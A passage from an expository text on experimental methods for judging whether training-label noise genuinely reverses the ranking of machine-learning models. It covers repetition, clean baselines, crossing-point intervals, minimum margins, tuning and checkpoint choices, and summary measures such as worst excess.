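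4. Train every learner at every rate, including zero. Then repeat everything with new starting weights, new errors and, if the data allow it, a new split into training and test sets.
5. Score all the trained models on the same correct test data.
6. For each pair of learners, calculate the gap in test error within each repetition, then the average gap and its standard error. Kendall's tau can summarise the whole order.
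7. Estimate the crossing points, with intervals.

To show that corruption reverses the ranking of two models, the gap between their scores must be reliably positive with clean training targets and reliably negative with corrupted ones, or the other way around. The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the gap varies. If its standard deviation across repetitions is 1 point, 16 repetitions reduce the standard error to 0.25 points, which is just enough to detect a gap of half a point.

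Repeated runs capture only the randomness that varies between them. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that find and remove corrupted training examples. Five repetitions gave almost identical results, but they varied only the starting point of the last stage, which sorts examples into groups by risk. Two reruns of the whole process, including network training, reproduced only some of the pairwise rankings.

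The confidence interval for a crossing point is wider when the gap between two learners' errors changes more slowly with noise. In the photograph example, A's error minus B's is −4 points without noise and rises by 0.4 points per percentage point of noise. If the standard error of the gap near the crossing is 0.8 points, the standard error of the crossing point is 0.8/0.4 = 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 14% noise. If the gap rose by only 0.1 points per percentage point, with the same standard error for the gap, the interval would be about 31 percentage points wide.

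A bootstrap is safer when the curves bend. It draws repetitions at random with replacement, recalculates the crossing point each time, and gives the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If the curves fail to cross in some draws, the report should include how often.

### How often learners swap places without any noise

Suppose learner A's true lead over learner B on correct labels is 0.5 points, and each learner's error varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If someone trains each learner once, B comes out ahead 24% of the time. Two such comparisons, both on correct labels, disagree about the order 36% of the time. An experimenter who trains each learner once on correct labels and once on noisy ones would therefore see the order reverse that often even if the noise had no effect.

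Testing whether a ranking survives corruption requires a second round of clean training as a baseline, which many studies omit. In this round, every learner is trained again on correct labels with new random choices. The baseline is the number of pairs of learners that change places between the two clean rounds. It is compared with the number that change places between a clean round and a corrupted round that differ in the same kinds of random choices. With ten learners, there are 45 pairs. If six of them change places between the clean rounds and eight between the clean and corrupted rounds, the corrupted labels account for about two of the eight changes.

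A small test set adds its own noise to a ranking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose between checkpoints using 36 questions, where the 95% interval around an accuracy near 50% is about ±16 points. On 500 questions, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points, as expected when people pick the highest of several noisy scores. The gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise, although the version that had ranked first in its family still ranked first.

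Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, show how to separate the effect of corruption from that of resampling. Their benchmark tests whether language models can predict how a program's running time and memory use grow with input size, and whether they can write programs with a requested growth rate. A measuring program produces the labels, and it agrees with human annotators on only 84% of the running-time labels and 82% of the memory labels. To test whether errors at that rate could reorder the models, the researchers corrupted the labels used for scoring rather than training labels, so they didn't have to retrain anything.

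The test used three experiments, each with 1,000 repetitions. The first drew a new sample of test problems and left the labels unchanged, the second corrupted the labels of the original problems, and the third did both. In each repetition, the first and third experiments used the same sample, so any difference between their results came from the corruption.

Randomly changing 15% of the time labels lowered every model's prediction score by between 13.7% and 14.3% of its original value, but did not change the order of any of the 45 pairs of models. Resampling the problems moved the scores more than the corruption did, with a standard deviation of 1.89 points compared with 1.10 points.

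The exception was memory prediction with labels shifted one step towards slower growth in memory use. Nine of 66 model pairs changed order, and Llama 4 Scout gained 5.0% while all the other models lost. Nearly 60% of Llama 4 Scout's mistakes had been exactly one step too low, so the patterned errors had a real effect by turning many of those mistakes into correct answers. But the top four models on this task were within about 3 points of each other, and the bootstrap standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points, so some of the order was already doubtful with the original labels.

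Chambon and colleagues also measured the benefit of giving every model the same errors. When they drew the errors separately for each model, the standard deviation of the difference between two models rose by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. Making up for that would require three to nine times as many repetitions. The factor may differ for errors in training data, because learners respond differently to the same wrong label, but sharing the errors takes no extra work.

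The equivalent design for a training study is to train every learner on both clean and corrupted versions of each random split. This takes much more compute, which probably explains why studies so often omit the clean repetitions.

### Setting a minimum margin

Even a repeatable reversal may be too small to matter. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) show how leaving out small reversals affects the count. They studied models that predict labels in a database of linked tables from a set of labelled examples, without further training. To test target leakage rather than wrong labels, they gave the labelled examples extra columns derived from the correct answers but left these columns out of the cases to be predicted, so the models could come to rely on information that was then missing.

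One study compared four variants of a model with a baseline version on 13 tasks, using macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every class equal weight. It counted a reversal whenever the difference in score changed sign, and excluded ties, meaning differences of at most 0.000001. Of the 92 remaining comparisons, which covered four kinds of leakage, 32 were reversals.

| Minimum difference, before and after | Reversals left |
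|---|---|
| None, apart from ties | 32 |
| 0.005 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 12 |

In one of the cases that drop out, a variant trailed the baseline by 0.0130 without leakage and led by 0.0003 with it, which is too small a lead to base a choice of model on. In one of the cases that stay, the difference went from −0.1415 to +0.1177, which could change a decision.

A margin doesn't replace repetition. Upendra and colleagues used one fixed sample of labelled examples and did not estimate how much the results would vary with another, so some of the 12 largest reversals could still be due to chance. The margin should also be fixed before anyone sees the results, since a researcher could otherwise double the count from 12 to 24 by choosing 0.005 instead of 0.02.

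Another option is to base the margin on the measured variation. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rescaling a table's numerical columns before feeding them to a neural network in *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*. They trained each selected combination 15 times and counted a win only if the difference exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations. The 15 runs shared one data split, so this margin accounts for variation from the starting weights and the order of examples, but not from the choice of data.

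### Choices that create or hide a reversal

Tuning alone can determine the result. Suppose learner G can use a weak or a strong penalty on large weights, and learner H has only one setting.

| Learner | Test error, correct labels | Test error, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| G, weak penalty | 10% | 26% |
| G, strong penalty | 12% | 17% |
| H | 13% | 19% |

If the experimenter tunes on correct labels and keeps those settings, G uses the weak penalty throughout, leading by 3 points without noise and trailing by 7 with it. If the experimenter retunes at each noise rate, G switches to the strong penalty and leads in both conditions. Keeping the settings fixed shows what happens when someone doesn't know that the labels are bad, while retuning shows what they could achieve if they knew. Experimenters should report which procedure they used.

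Retuning also requires choosing which labels to tune on. With two classes and 30% symmetric noise, the 9-point difference between G's two settings shrinks to 3.6 points on noisy validation labels, so a small validation set could miss it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that a noisy validation set is typically the only one available, because a clean one would need manual labelling. *crowd-hpo* (2025) reviewed experiments on learning from the labels of many non-expert annotators and found that none systematically tuned settings on noisy validation labels.

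The effect of noise in the validation set varies. *LiLAW* (2025) uses a validation set to weight training examples, and its method reached 75.20% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise whether that set was clean or noisy. In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025), a noisy validation set was about as useful for correcting CIFAR-10 labels as 1,500 to 3,000 clean examples, and more useful than the 1,000 that earlier methods had used. Both results concern particular methods, and systematic errors are riskier. If one learner gets clean validation labels, the others should also get them and be allowed to train on them.

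The choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking, as it did for ordinary training and Mixup on Mini-ImageNet. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* therefore reports three accuracies for each method: the best test accuracy during training, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the checkpoint where noisy validation accuracy peaks. The paper objects to the first two because both require the test set. This is a serious problem for the best accuracy, which uses the test labels to choose the checkpoint. The average doesn't require choosing a checkpoint this way, so anyone can commit to it in advance.

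A rule for choosing checkpoints can favour one model even if it does not use test labels. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compared ten trained copies of a graph neural network with ten of a simpler linear model at detecting intruders from records of computer activity. The graph network had a large lead when each copy was tested at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation data of harmless activity. But this rule selected the first checkpoint evaluated for six of the ten linear copies. When the same copies were compared on the same measure at the final checkpoint, the two averages were much closer. The audit also found four published systems whose code used test labels directly to select results.

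*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) describes a way to choose when to stop training without validation data, based on changes in the network's predictions on its training set. The same stopping rule, whether this one or another, has to be used at every noise rate.

Learners that discard suspicious examples differ in how many they discard, which can also distort a comparison. In the study of cleaning programs by Chen, Yu and their co-authors, a version that ignored how hard each example was to learn seemed best at low and moderate corruption because it removed the fewest correct examples, but it also found fewer of the corrupted ones. When the researchers made all versions find the same share of corrupted examples, the number of correct examples it removed more than tripled at 5% corruption, and the order reversed.

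Averages are comparable only if they cover the same data sets. In the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, one learner's averages omitted two data sets that had too many features for it to handle. The safest rule is to average over the data sets that every learner completed at every noise rate, and to list the failures separately. If a learner fails only under heavy noise, leaving out those runs would make it look more robust than it is.

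The choice of measure can change a ranking even without label noise. In the main experiments by Ye and colleagues, switching from accuracy to balanced accuracy changed which rescaling method ranked first for three of the five neural networks they tested. For a plain multilayer perceptron, the method with the highest accuracy (82.8%) ranked fourth on balanced accuracy. These differences are small, but reporting accuracy at one noise rate and balanced accuracy at another could make them look like a reversal caused by noise.

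### Reporting the result

The full set of error curves is the most useful report, because readers can look up each model's error at the noise rate they expect. Shorter summaries each leave out different information.

One option is to rank the learners at each noise level and average the ranks over data sets. Ye and colleagues did this for five rescaling methods on four data sets and five neural networks. At the highest noise level, 0.5, the method with the best average rank was one that uses the training targets to decide how to rescale, even though wrong targets could harm both its rescaling and the training.

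The experimenters replaced half of the labels with random ones, which is milder than it sounds because only a quarter of the labels in two-class data end up wrong. For numerical targets, the same level of corruption meant adding random errors with half the targets' standard deviation. Ranks make results on such different tasks comparable, but they don't show whether a learner lost by 0.1 points or by 20.

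Another option is to fit the S-shaped function f(Z) to each learner's accuracies, as Mirylenka and colleagues did. They measured accuracy at 20 noise rates from 0 to 95%, averaged over ten random splits, and always tested on correct labels. They compared learners by their lowest and highest accuracy, by the steepness c, and by the width of the range of Z in which accuracy climbs from 5% to 95% of the way between those limits. For a single curve, steepness and width are equivalent measures, since the width is 2·ln(19)/c ≈ 5.9/c.

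Averaged over 24 data sets, the SVM improved fastest as the share of correct labels grew. Nearest neighbours had a smaller gap between its lowest and highest accuracy, so changes in label quality could affect it less. Neither finding shows which was more accurate at a given noise rate. Z also stretches the low end of the noise range. With 1,000 training examples, going from 0 to 5% noise covers 4.0 units of Z, while going from 5% to 50% covers only 2.9. If an experiment raises noise in steps of 5%, a fitted crossing point below 5% therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

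Someone who has no idea of the noise rate may want to avoid a very bad choice. For that purpose, calculate how far each learner's error exceeds the best learner's at every rate, and take the largest excess:

worst excess of A = max over ε of [R_A(ε) − lowest error of any learner at ε].

The following invented learners show how the summaries can disagree.

| Learner | 0% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 40% noise | Average error | Average rank | Worst excess |
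|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10% | 13% | 17% | 40% | 20.0% | 1.50 | 14 points |
| K | 11% | 14% | 19% | 31% | 18.75% | 2.00 | 5 points |
| L | 14% | 17% | 21% | 26% | 19.5% | 2.50 | 4 points |

J has the best average rank, K the lowest average error and L the smallest worst excess. The average error weights 40% noise the same as no noise. If the four noise rates instead had probabilities of 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%, J would have the lowest expected error, at 13.75%, compared with 14.4% for K and 16.85% for L.

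If error changes linearly between the measured noise rates, J and K have equal error at about 23.6% noise, and K and L at about 25.7%. K is therefore the best choice only within a range of about two percentage points, even though it has the lowest average error. Someone who can estimate the noise rate even roughly would usually do better with J or L.
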